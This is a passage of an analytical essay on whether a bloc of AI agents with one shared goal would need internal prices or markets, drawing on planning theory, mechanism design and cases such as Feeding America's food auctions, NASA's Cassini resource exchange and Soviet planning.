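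The theorem concerns finding the exact best plan in the worst case, but the warehouse problem, which also has two agents with different observations, can be solved in a few lines of algebra. If the agents could share every observation immediately and without using any resources, they would face the problem of a single planner, which is easier in the worst case, and much easier if their combined observations reveal the whole situation. A bloc therefore needs less computation for planning when it puts more resources into communication.

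Separate owners face this difficulty too, because they also act on different observations. In addition, they have to guess what the others want. Shalizi points out in a notebook entry that in the standard theory of complete markets, buyers and sellers would have to follow an enormous number of prices, including prices for deliveries that depend on future events. Real firms manage with rules that work well enough, and a bloc can do the same.

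### Planning an economy on a computer

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012), an essay on Francis Spufford's book about Soviet planners, *Red Plenty*, estimates how much computation a central plan needs. The essay considers linear programming, the technique that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for choosing the best plan within fixed limits on resources. Linear programming requires that the goal be a weighted sum of outputs and that doubling the output take twice the inputs. It also chooses among production methods, while the repeated rounds in the coal and steel example only balance a plan whose methods someone has already chosen.

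With n variables, m constraints and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee Shalizi knew of was a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε).

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. But the plan also has to count a winter coat in Smolensk and one in Moscow as different goods, much as Hayek had argued for machines. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion variables. If constraints grow in step with variables, a problem with a thousand times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long to solve. Starting from Shalizi's one second, a single plan would take about a thousand years.

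This is an estimate for one desktop computer running a general-purpose method. A bloc with large data centres would have far more computing power, but it could use all of it only if the calculation divided well among many machines. Shalizi also considered whether an economy might have a special structure that made planning easier to compute. He doubted that it would split into independent parts, since almost everything needs labour. An economy of AI agents would have the same problem, since almost everything in it would need electricity and chips.

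In November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm for linear programming that settled one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists it among several AI-driven advances in the field. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, earlier methods with a polynomial guarantee could need more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so its number of operations is bounded by a power of the number of variables and constraints, however long the numbers are.

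The change is smaller for economic planners, because their main difficulty was the number of goods rather than precision. The number of goods made the plan take a thousand years, and a strongly polynomial guarantee doesn't by itself mean that the time grows more slowly as goods are added. In Shalizi's formula, reducing the permitted error from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples the number of steps, and a planner whose figures for coal stocks are off by 2 per cent gains little from an exact solution anyway.

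On Shalizi's assumptions, an algorithm whose running time grew only in proportion to the number of variables would cut the thousand years to about 17 minutes. But the planners would still need current figures for 12 billion combinations of product and place, and for everything each factory could make from them. Even honest reports take time to collect and go out of date.

Linear programming also leaves out economies of scale. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway however few passengers it carries, so a plan can't include a tenth of a flight at a tenth of the cost. Shalizi notes that problems with such fixed costs are generally intractable, and that markets don't handle them ideally either, because monopolies tend to form.

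Someone also has to choose the weights in the weighted sum. Shalizi doubted that even a dictator could compare millions of goods this way, deciding, for example, how many towels a coat is worth. A bloc has an easier task if its goal concerns only a few final results, such as the amount of energy it can produce. It then has to weigh only those results against each other, and it can get the contribution of steel or copper from the calculation.

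An organisation rarely needs the best possible plan for everything at once. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave language models standard problems in managing stock, directing queues and choosing which products to offer. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched or beat the best existing method on almost every problem, even when it had to write a general algorithm before seeing the cases. So agents at a port could probably produce excellent plans for their own cranes and warehouses if somebody could specify the problem clearly.

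A bloc could break its overall plan into many local problems of this kind, a shortcut Shalizi considered for the Soviet plan. Each computer would solve its own part and ignore its effects on the rest, which would make it "something very much like a firm", even if the state owned it. The parts' plans would then conflict, such as when two factories counted on the same tonne of copper. Shalizi thought the parts could remove the worst of these conflicts by exchanging prices and quantities, but that in general this wouldn't be enough to find the best prices for the whole economy quickly.

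## Whether internal prices need separate owners

Factories that exchange prices to settle conflicts between their plans look a lot like firms in a market. Mises would have said that these prices mean nothing unless each factory owns what it trades. A market does four jobs at once, and whether he was right depends on which of them these prices have to do.

A market conveys information about scarcity, as when a higher price leads users of tin to economise. It motivates owners to use things well, because they keep the gains. It moves resources to people who have done well in the past, since they have more money to spend. It also lets dissenters with money act on their own judgement, because they don't have to convince anyone before they spend it.

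A bloc of agents with one goal needs the information that prices carry, but not the incentives they provide. It does need to fund good units and leave room for dissent, but it can do both by adjusting budgets, without giving any unit the right to keep what it earns. For example, headquarters can give more to a unit with a good record, provided it can tell skill from luck. So whether a bloc has to rebuild markets depends mostly on whether prices can carry information when nobody owns anything.

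### Six hours of computing time

Suppose two research units in the bloc share six hours on a large computer. The first unit contributes 12x − x² to the shared goal if it gets x hours, and the second contributes 8y − y² if it gets y hours. Each unit knows only its own formula, and the coordinator knows neither.

The coordinator announces a price p and asks each unit how many hours it would request if p were subtracted from its value for each hour. Extra time is worth 12 − 2x an hour to the first unit when it already has x hours, so it requests 6 − p/2 hours. Extra time is worth 8 − 2y an hour to the second when it already has y hours, so it requests 4 − p/2. Together they request 10 − p hours. The coordinator raises the price from zero until the requests total six hours, at p = 4. The first unit then gets four hours and the second gets two, for a total value of 32 + 12 = 44. An equal split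 would give 27 + 15 = 42.

Lange proposed that a planning board find prices in the same way. Neither unit owns the computer or keeps a profit, and the units count p as a cost only because the coordinator asked them to. The price still measures scarcity. With a seventh hour of computer time, the price would fall to 3 and total value would rise by 3.5 to 47.5, so the bloc should obtain that hour if it costs less than 3.5.

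Ownership can make such a price less accurate. Suppose the first unit has a selfish owner who pays for its hours, keeps the remaining value, and knows the second unit's formula. By asking for less time, the owner lowers the price of every hour the unit gets. The owner profits most by taking about 2.7 hours at a price of about 1.3, which raises the profit from 16 to 21. The total value drops to about 40.4, less than an equal split would produce. With hundreds of owners, none could move the price much, and most of this loss would disappear.

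Mathematicians call p a Lagrange multiplier. To find the best plan that uses exactly six hours, they maximise

12x − x² + 8y − y² − p(x + y − 6).

For any given p, one part of this expression contains only x, another contains only y, and 6p is a constant. Each unit can therefore maximise its own part without knowing anything about the other, a method called dual decomposition. The two maximised parts and the constant add up to

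(12 − p)²/4 + (8 − p)²/4 + 6p.

This sum is never less than the value of the best plan. At p = 3 it is 44.5, so if the units report what they would gain at that price, the coordinator knows that no plan is worth more than 44.5. The sum reaches its minimum of 44 at p = 4, and the coordinator moves towards that minimum by raising the price whenever the units ask for too much.

Whether the price settles depends on how much the coordinator changes it each time. If the coordinator raises the price by half the excess demand each time, the price goes from 0 to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. If the coordinator changes it by twice the excess demand, the price jumps between 0 and 8 forever, even though both units are honest.

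### Kantorovich's valuations

Kantorovich found prices of this kind inside a planned economy. Gardner (1990) recounts in *L. V. Kantorovich* that engineers from the Soviet Plywood Trust asked him in 1937 how to get the most peeled wood from eight machines while keeping the types of wood in fixed proportions. The problem included no prices, but Kantorovich solved it by giving each type of wood a value, which he called a resolving multiplier.

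In Gardner's simplified example, a plan calls for two machines to peel equal amounts of two types of wood, A and B. In a given time, the first machine can peel 10 units of either type, and the second can peel 20 units of A or 40 of B. The planner starts by valuing each unit of A at 5 and each unit of B at 3. The first machine then produces more value by peeling A (50 against 30), and the second by peeling B (120 against 100). This yields too little A, so the planner raises the value of A to 6, and the second machine now produces 120 with either type. In the best plan, the first machine peels only A and the second splits its time equally between A and B, which yields 20 units of each.

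The values don't fully determine this plan. At 6 and 3, any mix is equally good for the second machine, so someone has to tell its operator to divide the time equally. This happens often in linear problems. Koopmans's Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), lists the conditions that connect an optimal plan to its prices. One is that every process in use exactly breaks even, so a manager can't tell from profit alone how much to use each one. An agent in the bloc can follow an instruction about the amount.

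Koopmans called the theory "pre-institutional" because it starts from technology and human needs and leaves open whether the prices come from competition or planning. Kantorovich later renamed his multipliers "objectively determined valuations", partly, Gardner explains, to keep Soviet critics from accusing him of using a subjective theory of value.

Valuations worked out for one factory may leave out what its materials are worth elsewhere, as Kantorovich learned from a railway-car plant in Leningrad. The plant used his method to cut its scrap metal by half. Nearby steel plants had depended on that scrap, and party officials summoned him for supposedly sabotaging the economy.

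A commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) objected that planners can't assume that methods suited to one firm will make a whole society efficient. This is a fair criticism of the computing example, which gave each unit a formula for its contribution to the goal, because a real research unit may not know its contribution.

### Passing values along a chain

One way to find what each unit contributes is to work backwards from the finished product. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, built a market in which AI agents buy a half-finished task, carry out one step and sell it to the next agent. The last agent collects the reward for the finished task, and the resale prices pass credit back to the agents who worked on it earlier.

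Suppose the finished task is worth 10, the first step costs 2, and the last step costs 3. The half-finished task is then worth 7 to an agent that can finish it. If that agent pays 7, the agent that did the first step earns 5 after costs. But if only one agent can do the last step, it will offer as little as possible. If it offers 1, no agent will do the first step, and the task, which would have produced a net gain of 5, doesn't get done. In a simulation by Gemp and colleagues, the market collapsed in this way when there was no competition.

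An earlier theory avoided the problem by assuming that every agent had an exact clone bidding against it, which would push the offer up to 7. Gemp and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Clones compete away all of each other's profit, so no owner would clone an agent or let a rival do so. They tested similar but not identical agents that could learn to bid somewhat less than a task was worth to them. Markets of these agents completed tasks more often than systems in which one controller assigned the work.

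The bloc's agents can make clones freely and don't mind earning nothing, whereas those owners would refuse both. The agents don't need clones to set the price, since a single agent would honestly report that the half-finished task was worth 7. The success of these markets is therefore good evidence that prices can coordinate AI agents, but weak evidence that the agents need owners.

### Tasks that need a minimum amount

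In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a single price to divide a language model's computing among questions. They assume that reasoning about a question is worth nothing until it reaches a certain length. Past that threshold, more reasoning helps a lot at first and then less and less. Their system predicts the threshold for each question, finds the price at which total demand fits the budget, and gives nothing to questions that aren't worth their cost at that price. When computing was scarce, accuracy was up to three times as high as when every question got the same amount.

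The tests used batches of 500 questions, so dropping one question freed only a small part of the budget. A price can fail when there are only a few large tasks. Suppose two units share six hours, and each has a job that is worth 20 if it gets four hours and nothing if it gets less. At any price below 5 an hour, the units ask for eight hours in total. Above 5, they ask for none. At exactly 5, each unit is indifferent, so the coordinator could give four hours to one of them. But that leaves two hours unused, and Koopmans's conditions also require anything left over to have a price of zero, so no hourly price supports the best plan.

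A price for packages does support it. The coordinator could charge nothing for fewer than four hours and 20 for four or more. The unit with four hours then has no reason to give them up, and the other unit has no reason to ask for them.

### Why honest agents still reveal prices

Agents can't find the best plan without revealing prices in this wider sense, even if all of them are honest. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved this in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*. In their model, each agent knows what every possible allocation of resources is worth to it, and the aim is to maximise the sum of these values. The agents can exchange any messages over any number of rounds. If they always end up with the best allocation, anyone who knows the messages and the rules of the exchange can work out a set of prices that supports it.

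These prices can differ from agent to agent, and they apply to whole allocations instead of single units of a good. They support the chosen allocation if no agent would be better off with a different one after prices are subtracted, and no other allocation would bring in more total money if the agents paid. In a survey chapter, Segal describes such prices as budget sets, from which each agent confirms that the proposed allocation is its best option.

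For example, suppose headquarters has one spare machine and asks two agents whether they value it at more than 5. The first says yes and the second says no, so headquarters gives it to the first. Nobody has mentioned a price, but the answers imply one, because at a price of 5 the first agent would take the machine and the second would not.

The proof generalises this example. Suppose the agents have settled on a plan. An agent's price for switching to an alternative is the largest amount by which it could still prefer that alternative, given everything it has said. At these prices, no agent can gain by switching. For any alternative, the agents' prices can't add up to more than zero. If they did, the agents could have had values that fitted everything they said but made the alternative better overall, and they would have chosen the wrong plan. This follows because each agent answers from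 its own values alone, so any values that fit one agent's answers can occur together with any values that fit the others' answers.

The result means that a bloc has to rebuild prices, but not necessarily a market. If every agent sent headquarters a complete list of its values, those lists would contain supporting prices too, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer trade to central planning. The theorem also assumes that each agent knows its own values, and the research unit above may not know its own.

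For many goods, the prices are simple. Leonid Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter had earlier shown that in economies with divisible goods and no economies of scale, no method in a broad class needs fewer numbers than ordinary market prices to confirm that an allocation is efficient. In the computing example, a single price would be enough for a thousand units.

### When items are useful only together

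Prices become much more complicated when items are indivisible and some are useful only in combination. A crane, a berth and a crew form seven possible bundles, counting single items, pairs and all three together. L items form 2ᴸ − 1 bundles, which is more than a billion for 30 items. Nisan and Segal proved that finding the best way to divide such items between two agents can take at least as much communication as listing one agent's value for every bundle.

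Accepting a less than perfect plan doesn't help much. With two agents, headquarters can always get at least half of the best possible value by giving everything to the agent that values the full set more. To guarantee more than half with 40 items, the agents may have to exchange about 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal estimated would take a typist 164 years. Machines that send a gigabyte a second could do it in 17 seconds, but they would need about 171 days for 60 items and more than 400,000 years for 80.

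These figures are for the worst case, in which knowing the value of one set of items reveals little about the value of another. Most of a bloc's problems probably have more structure. If the items are substitutes in a technical sense, one price per item is enough, and agents can find the prices with a manageable amount of communication. If the items are identical, as hours of computing are, agents can get close to the best plan with few messages. Planning is harder when different items have to be available at the same time, as berths, cranes and crews do.

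In *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, Shalizi wondered whether there is an exact trade-off between centralising knowledge and the burden of taking part in a complete set of markets. The case of bundles suggests that both reporting everything to the centre and finding all the bundle prices can take an enormous number of messages.

A bloc avoids the extra messages that separate owners need to keep each other honest. Nisan and Segal discuss payments that charge each agent for the loss its participation causes the others. Calculating these payments can multiply communication by up to the number of agents plus one, which is eleven for ten agents. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2020) constructs cases in which calculating payments takes far more communication than making the decision.

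### When a quota is better than a price

A bloc that knows how to find prices may still do better without them. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) considers a headquarters that must send instructions before anyone knows exactly what production will cost. It can send a quota, such as "make 10 parts", or a price, such as "keep producing until the next part would cost more than 10". The producer then discovers its costs and follows the instruction.

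If headquarters knew the costs in advance, either instruction could lead to the same output, so the choice matters only because of uncertainty. Weitzman's producers maximise profit, but a loyal unit given the same instruction would make the same number of parts. The problem therefore doesn't depend on a conflict of interest.

Let b be how fast the benefit of an extra part falls as output rises, and let c be how fast its cost rises. If σ² is the variance of the unexpected change in that cost, the advantage of a price over a quota is approximately

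Δ = σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

A price is therefore better if c is greater than b, and a quota is better if b is greater than c.

Suppose headquarters expects that at an output of 10, one more part would cost 10 and be worth 10. The actual cost is 2 higher or 2 lower with equal probability, so σ² = 4. Let c = 2, meaning that the cost of one more part rises by 2 with each part made. Under a quota, the unit makes 10 parts either way. At a price of 10, it makes 9 when costs are high and 11 when they are low. Adjusting output this way gains 1 on average if every part is worth 10. But the value of one more part falls by b with each part made, which reduces the gain by b/2. The price is therefore better by 0.5 if b = 1, but the quota is better by 1.5 if b = 5.

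Weitzman thought b was large for goods that have to fit into a tightly coordinated plan. If a factory makes too few specialised ball bearings, workers and machines further down the line stand idle, whereas extra bearings only sit in storage. By contrast, b is zero if headquarters can buy or sell any quantity outside at a fixed price. Internal prices may therefore work best in a bloc that can still trade at outside prices, which form when owners outside the bloc trade with each other. A bloc that absorbs all its suppliers would have more reason to use quotas.

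Loyal agents have other options if there is time. The unit could report its actual cost and let headquarters choose the output. This is better than a quota by σ²/(2(b + c)), which is about 0.67 for b = 1 and 0.29 for b = 5. Headquarters could also send its full schedule of benefits and let the unit choose. Weitzman left out these longer messages because he assumed they would cost too much. He also pointed out that the schedule doesn't help if the benefit depends on the total output of many units, since each unit controls only its own.

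With several producers, prices become more attractive. Suppose that, in the case with b = 5, three smaller units replace the single one and together have the same expected cost curve. If their costs vary independently, the price is better than quotas by about 0.17, because units with high costs cut back and units with low costs expand, so total output varies less. But if the same surprise affects all three, as it might if they use identical methods, quotas are still better by 1.5.

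For units that make the same product, Weitzman mentions an even better solution, fixing the total and letting a price divide it. In this example, that gains about 0.67 over separate quotas. The computing example divided its six hours this way. But *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that this is never the best method for complements, such as bearings and the axles they fit.

### Markups, ideas and large investments

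A bloc's internal prices don't need markups like those of the chip maker and the device maker, so they can equal the cost of making one more item. That cost is zero for an idea that someone has already worked out. Suppose ten units value a new production process at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A seller who has to charge them all the same price can earn at most 30, for example by charging 5. The four units that value the process at less than 5 then go without it, and the total value is 45 instead of 55. The seller would also turn down research that costs 40, because it couldn't recover the cost. A bloc would pay for the research and give the result to all ten units, but it would still have to ask each unit what the process was worth before deciding.

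Finding the right prices also takes time. Adding up a million units' demands takes about twenty steps, so ten rounds of price changes would take about 200. Conditions may change before the prices settle, so a bloc would often have to act on partly wrong prices and correct them as it goes, as markets do.

Current prices can be especially misleading for large investments. Suppose the bloc in the computing example considers buying a second computer that would add four hours and cost 12. At the current price of 4, those hours seem to be worth 16. But with ten hours available, the price would fall to zero, and the total value would rise only from 44 to 52. The computer is therefore worth 8, and buying it would be a mistake. To find this out, headquarters would have to ask both units what they would do with ten hours in total, and it could believe their answers.

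## Organisations with one purpose that set up internal markets

Organisations rarely use prices to divide resources among their own units. Weitzman wrote in 1974 that private companies almost never do so, and concluded that internal prices fail the market test. A few charities, space missions and teams of robots are exceptions. Their members mostly want the same result, so their experience gives some idea of what a bloc could gain from bidding.

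### The queue for donated food

Feeding America is a charity that passes donated food to about 200 regional food banks in the United States. In 2005 it stopped assigning truckloads from the centre and let the food banks bid for them. Prendergast (2017), who served on the committee that designed the new system, describes the change in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*.

Under the old system, Feeding America offered each truckload to the food bank at the head of a queue. That food bank had four to six hours to accept, and it lost its place even if it refused. A food bank moved up the queue if it had received little food relative to its "Goal Factor", roughly the number of poor people in its area. A food bank with 1 per cent more need received about 1 per cent more food, as the queue's designers intended.

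However, about three quarters of the food banks' supplies came directly from local manufacturers, distributors and shops, and Feeding America knew little about these supplies. It didn't know which food banks had full fridges or which were short of pasta. This was local knowledge in Hayek's sense, and it changed from week to week. The committee kept returning to the Idaho food bank, which was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full.

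The food banks all wanted to feed hungry people, but each was responsible for its own region. Some directors feared that large food banks would use a market to outmanoeuvre small ones. One of them, John Arnold, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The food banks' aims were therefore closer to one another than those of ordinary firms, but not as close as those of the agents in a bloc.

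### Bidding with shares

Food banks now bid with "shares", a currency they can spend only within the system. Feeding America gave each food bank an initial budget in proportion to its Goal Factor. On a typical day, Feeding America auctions about fifty truckloads in two rounds of sealed bids, and the highest bidder for each load pays what it bid. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes all the shares spent that day among the food banks, again in proportion to need. If they spend 10,000 shares in total, a food bank with 1 per cent of the total need gets 100 back. It ends the day with 500 fewer shares if it spent 600, and 100 more if it bought nothing.

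The food banks thus choose what to claim, though the centre still decides how much each region should be able to claim. Feeding America also issues more shares when the supply of food grows, which keeps prices steady enough for past prices to guide new bids. Small food banks can borrow shares without interest or split a truckload with others. Bids can go as low as minus 2,000 shares, so a food bank can receive shares for taking a load that nobody else wants. Food banks can also auction their own surplus and keep the proceeds.

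Feeding America offered to bid for any food bank that preferred not to bid itself. None accepted, except to cover a director's holiday. Arnold became one of the system's keenest supporters. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auctions still run twice a day.

### What the food banks gained

In the auctions from 2005 to 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. The old queue had treated a pound of each as equal. Food banks with good local supplies bought less food but chose more popular kinds, and often left shares unspent. Those that mostly bought cheaper food got 66 per cent more of it than the queue would have given them, and 10 per cent more of the expensive kinds. Prendergast found that much of the value came from temporary adjustments, such as when a food bank had received too much of one thing that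 month.

Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimated that the reallocation made the food 21 per cent more valuable, a gain of $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million in transport. Donations also rose by over 100 million pounds of food, though that increase is harder to attribute to bidding. Food banks' own surplus added only about 12 million pounds a year. Prendergast told Chicago Booth Magazine, in *How Do You Help Food Banks Get Exactly the Food They Need?*, that donors liked the quicker collections, but Hurricane Katrina struck weeks after the auctions began and may also have brought in donations.

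Altmann's *Choice by Design* estimated each food bank's needs from its bids between 2014 and 2017, then simulated other ways of allocating the same food to measure how much each part of the system contributed. It put the total gain over the old queue at the equivalent of 105 extra tons of food a day, on an actual supply of 320 tons. The queue could offer a load to only about ten food banks before the load had to go back to the donor. Offering each load to every food bank accounted for 17 of the 105 tons. Auctioning loads one at a time, so that each went to the food bank that wanted it most, added another 38. Auctioning a whole batch together added the remaining 50, because food banks could see what else was available before committing.

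A bloc could get most of this without a market. Its headquarters could announce the day's loads to every agent, which requires good communication but no currency, and the agents could honestly report how much they wanted each load. They would still need a common unit for comparing their needs. Shares provide one, because a food bank that bids 5,000 shares for cereal gives up whatever else it could have bought with them. Agents that can estimate how much a load contributes to the shared goal could report that estimate instead.

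Nobody has tested the auctions against a centre that asks every food bank each morning what it has and what it needs. Prendergast found that a better central formula fell far short of the auctions, but that formula used only the information Feeding America already had. Altmann couldn't simulate a system that allocates loads in batches without bids, because the computation was too difficult. The case is therefore strong evidence that the centre lacked important local knowledge, but weaker evidence that only bidding could supply it.

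One of Altmann's simulations shows how much harm that ignorance can do. When Feeding America assigned loads at random in proportion to need in the simulation, and food banks could hardly ever refuse them, the result was worse than distributing nothing, because unwanted food filled the food banks' warehouses. Giving local agents the right to refuse is much simpler than building a market, and even a bloc that planned everything else centrally would probably want to give its agents that right.

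Prendergast thought the auctions worked partly because food arrives every day, so a food bank that finds nothing suitable can save its shares for later. A bloc could use a similar system for lorries or computing time, but it would be less suited to a one-off decision, such as where to build a port.

### Trading mass and power on Cassini

NASA's Cassini spacecraft left for Saturn in 1997. The teams building its instruments competed for mass, electrical power, data rate and money, and the project had them trade these resources during construction. Everyone wanted the mission to succeed, but each team also wanted its own instrument to do well. Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1994), in *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management*, note that this gave the teams a reason to misreport what they needed.

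NASA projects normally keep a central reserve for teams that run into trouble. Robin Hanson, who managed the Cassini market as a doctoral student, wrote in a 1999 email, *Re: JPL: Cassini Mission Status*, that this rewards the wrong behaviour because the reserve goes to whichever teams show how desperate they are. Wessen and Porter (2013), in *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad*, add that teams ask for more than they need because they expect a cut, and that the manager, who can't tell who is exaggerating, often cuts everyone equally.

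Cassini instead gave its entire reserve, about 15 per cent of the resources, to the teams at the start and promised to fly every instrument that arrived on time and within its limits (Matson, 2011, *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation*). A team that later needed more had to trade for it, and senior managers could veto any trade. Software and a broker helped find deals among three or four teams. For example, one team might give mass to a second, which paid money to a third, which gave power to the first.

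All 18 instruments flew, 12 on the Cassini orbiter and six on the Huygens probe it carried. *On Coming In Under Budget and On Performance* (Kosmann, 2017) reports that the total cost of the orbiter's instruments rose by 0.9 per cent and their total mass fell by 7 per cent. A similar exchange for the Terra satellite had similar results. By contrast, *Optimization of space system development resources* (Kosmann, Sarkani and Mazzuchi) found that costs grew by an average of 74 per cent in 26 sets of NASA instruments whose managers reallocated resources by judgement.

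The gap is striking, but it comes from only two missions, and their managers chose to try trading. Wessen and Porter mention other NASA managers who decided against it because they feared the consequences if it failed. Cassini's starting budgets also included the reserve, whereas other missions may have counted spending from their reserves as growth. That could account for perhaps 15 to 18 percentage points of the gap. The promise to fly every instrument delivered on time may also have helped, with or without trading.

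Most of the problems the exchange solved would not arise in a bloc. Matson writes that under the usual method, teams hide whatever they haven't used, in case the manager takes it. In half a dozen cases, all the world's experts on an instrument's technology already worked for one of the teams, so the manager had nobody impartial to ask.

If teams are honest, a central reserve can also be smaller than separate reserves. Suppose twelve teams have independent needs for extra mass, each with a standard deviation of 5 kilograms. If each team keeps enough to cover two standard deviations, they hold 120 kilograms in total. A shared reserve that covers two standard deviations of their combined need takes only about 35 kilograms, because the teams are unlikely to all run over at once. Trading can achieve the same saving, but only if the teams find the right deals in time.

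The designers of an exchange can also leave out something that matters. Guikema (2007), in *A proposal for including technical failure risk in market-based resource reallocation*, suggested adding the risk of failure to the resources that teams trade, since a team might save mass by making a part weaker. A loyal team wouldn't do this to get ahead, but it might do it by mistake if it didn't know how much the rest of the spacecraft depended on that part.

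### Auctions among robots

Teams of robots come closer to a bloc, because their designer gives them a shared goal. *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Dias, Zlot, Kalra and Stentz, 2006) surveys systems in which robots bid for tasks. Each robot bids its estimate of what a task would require, such as distance or battery power, and the robot with the lowest bid gets the task. No robot has an owner who profits from the sale, and the bids serve only to bring together information that each robot has about itself.

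Suppose robot A stands at kilometre 0 of a road and robot B at kilometre 10. The team has to visit sites at kilometres 3 and 6 while travelling as little as possible. If the team auctions the site at 6 first, B wins it with a bid of 4 kilometres against A's 6. The site at 3 is then 3 kilometres from either robot, so the total is 7. But A could have visited both sites on one trip of 6 kilometres.

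The robots can correct this by trading again. Suppose A won the site at 3. B would save 4 kilometres by giving up the site at 6, and A would travel only 3 more to take it, so B gives it to A. In a larger team, a series of such trades can stop before it reaches the best plan, because an improvement may require several robots to swap tasks at the same time.

A central computer that knew all the positions could have found the 6-kilometre route immediately. Dias and colleagues place auctions between full central planning and robots that decide everything for themselves. Full central planning works best for small teams with good information. Auctions become more useful when there are many robots, conditions change quickly, or the radio link to the centre may fail. A bloc would therefore sometimes use auctions to save computation and communication.

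### Sears and its separate divisions

Internal markets can also damage an organisation. Eddie Lampert, the hedge-fund manager who chaired the American retailer Sears Holdings, announced in January 2008 that its business units would get much more autonomy. He said the company had needed central management to merge Sears with Kmart, but it was now time to "empower individual businesses". In his *Letter from the Chairman* (2009), he reported that the units had their own boards, leadership teams and internal accounts. The plan resembled the "divisions" that Hanson had imagined.

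But the divisions shared shops, staff and customers. According to *Sears*, an article from Harvard's D3 Institute, some divisions cut their sales staff's hours and assumed other divisions' staff would fill the gap. Kenmore, the company's own appliance brand, got worse floor space than outside brands that supplied the appliance division more cheaply.

Suppose a sales assistant costs the tools division 100 a day and brings in 60 for that division and 70 for the appliance division next to it. The tools division gains 40 by cutting the assistant, but the company loses 30. The two divisions could agree to split the wages, but they would have to work out how much each benefited, and each would have a reason to understate its benefit.

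Sears's revenue fell by almost 40 per cent in the years after 2008, but the reorganisation can't be the only cause. Chain Store Age's *Sears chairman fires back at investors* (2007) shows that quarterly earnings had dropped by 99 per cent before it began. The company had also cut its capital spending, although Lampert denied that this had hurt sales, according to RetailWire's *Sears Still Seeking Relevancy* (2008). He later argued in a letter to shareholders, covered by Fortune (2016), that critics were ignoring how much retail had changed. The examples of staffing and floor space are better evidence against the divisions than the fall in revenue.

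Agents in a bloc would have no reason to exploit their neighbours in this way. But the agent in charge of tools might see only the 60 in its own accounts. If headquarters told every agent to go by its own accounts, a loyal agent could make the same cut without knowing that it did harm. A bloc that gives its units separate accounts therefore has to identify the effects they have on each other, or let the units consult each other before they act.

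### Armies that delegate without prices

Armies have long given local commanders wide discretion without using prices. The Prussian army developed the practice in the nineteenth century, and the US Army now calls it mission command. A commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, and leaves much of the method to them. For example, a company is ordered to hold a bridge so that the division can cross the river by morning. The company finds the bridge destroyed but discovers a ford a kilometre upstream. Its captain knows the division needs a crossing, so the company holds the ford instead.

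Stating the purpose of an order works in almost the opposite way to Hayek's example of tin, because the captain can adapt only by knowing the reason for the order. It is useful when a local agent has to find a substitute that nobody listed in advance. It also partly answers Shah's complaint that a large company's plan is too complicated for each worker to understand, since the captain needs to know only the part of the plan that the bridge served.

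A stated purpose is less helpful for dividing scarce supplies, such as fuel that forty battalions all want. Armies usually divide these by rank and priority. For example, a commander names one unit as the main effort and supports it first. This is quick but crude, because the main unit may get its last, barely useful tonne of fuel before another unit gets its first. A bloc could state an operation's purpose and also announce an internal price for fuel to help its agents judge how much to use.

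Soldiers share a goal less completely than a bloc's agents would, since soldiers also want to survive and officers want promotion. It is also hard to measure how much delegation helps armies win, because an army that delegates has to train its officers well, and good training would help under any system of command.

### Why Soviet planning is a poor test

The Soviet Union was the largest economy to run mostly on central instructions. Its planners faced both dishonesty and scattered knowledge, though its failures are often taken as evidence against all planning. Suppose a factory can make 120 tonnes of steel and has a target of 100. If it makes 120, its manager earns a bonus this year but gets a target of 120 next year, with no room for accidents. The manager is better off making 102 and reporting that the factory can do no more, an incentive problem that economists call the ratchet effect.

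Managers also asked for more materials than they needed and hoarded the surplus, because deliveries were unreliable. Hoarding made deliveries to everyone else less reliable. In Uzbekistan in the 1970s and early 1980s, officials reported large amounts of cotton that nobody had grown. Even a planner with unlimited computing power would have drawn up bad plans from such figures.

Targets caused trouble even when the reports were accurate. Soviet factories with a target in tonnes for sheet glass made it too thick, and those with a target in square metres made it too thin. A loyal agent that knew the glass was for windows would ignore the literal target and make glass of the right thickness. If it didn't know what the glass was for, it could make the same mistake.

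When a Soviet machine plant ran out of steel, the cause might have been that managers at a steelworks had hidden its capacity, that planners had used figures that were months out of date, or that nobody had discovered a better process. A bloc of agents with one goal would avoid only the first problem. Figures for total output don't show which of the three caused a shortage.

The defence industry seems to offer a better test, since it had priority for materials and its military inspectors could reject bad work. It produced advanced rockets and aircraft, which suggests that central planning can achieve a few urgent aims. But it did so partly by taking the best people and materials from the rest of the economy, and planners who give one sector whatever it needs have avoided weighing those needs against other uses.

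The Soviet record could also make planning look easier than it would be for a very large bloc. Soviet planners could consult world market prices and copy foreign products, and unofficial fixers arranged swaps between factories when planned supplies didn't arrive. A bloc could let its agents arrange such swaps openly, but if it owned nearly everything, it would have few outside prices to consult or products to copy.

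## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

People who know different things usually want different things too, so researchers can't tell from the record of human organisations which problems come from dispersed information and which from conflicting goals. They can separate the two by giving several copies of one AI model the same task but different facts. This is an experimental version of the economists' team problem, except that real agents may also handle their facts badly.

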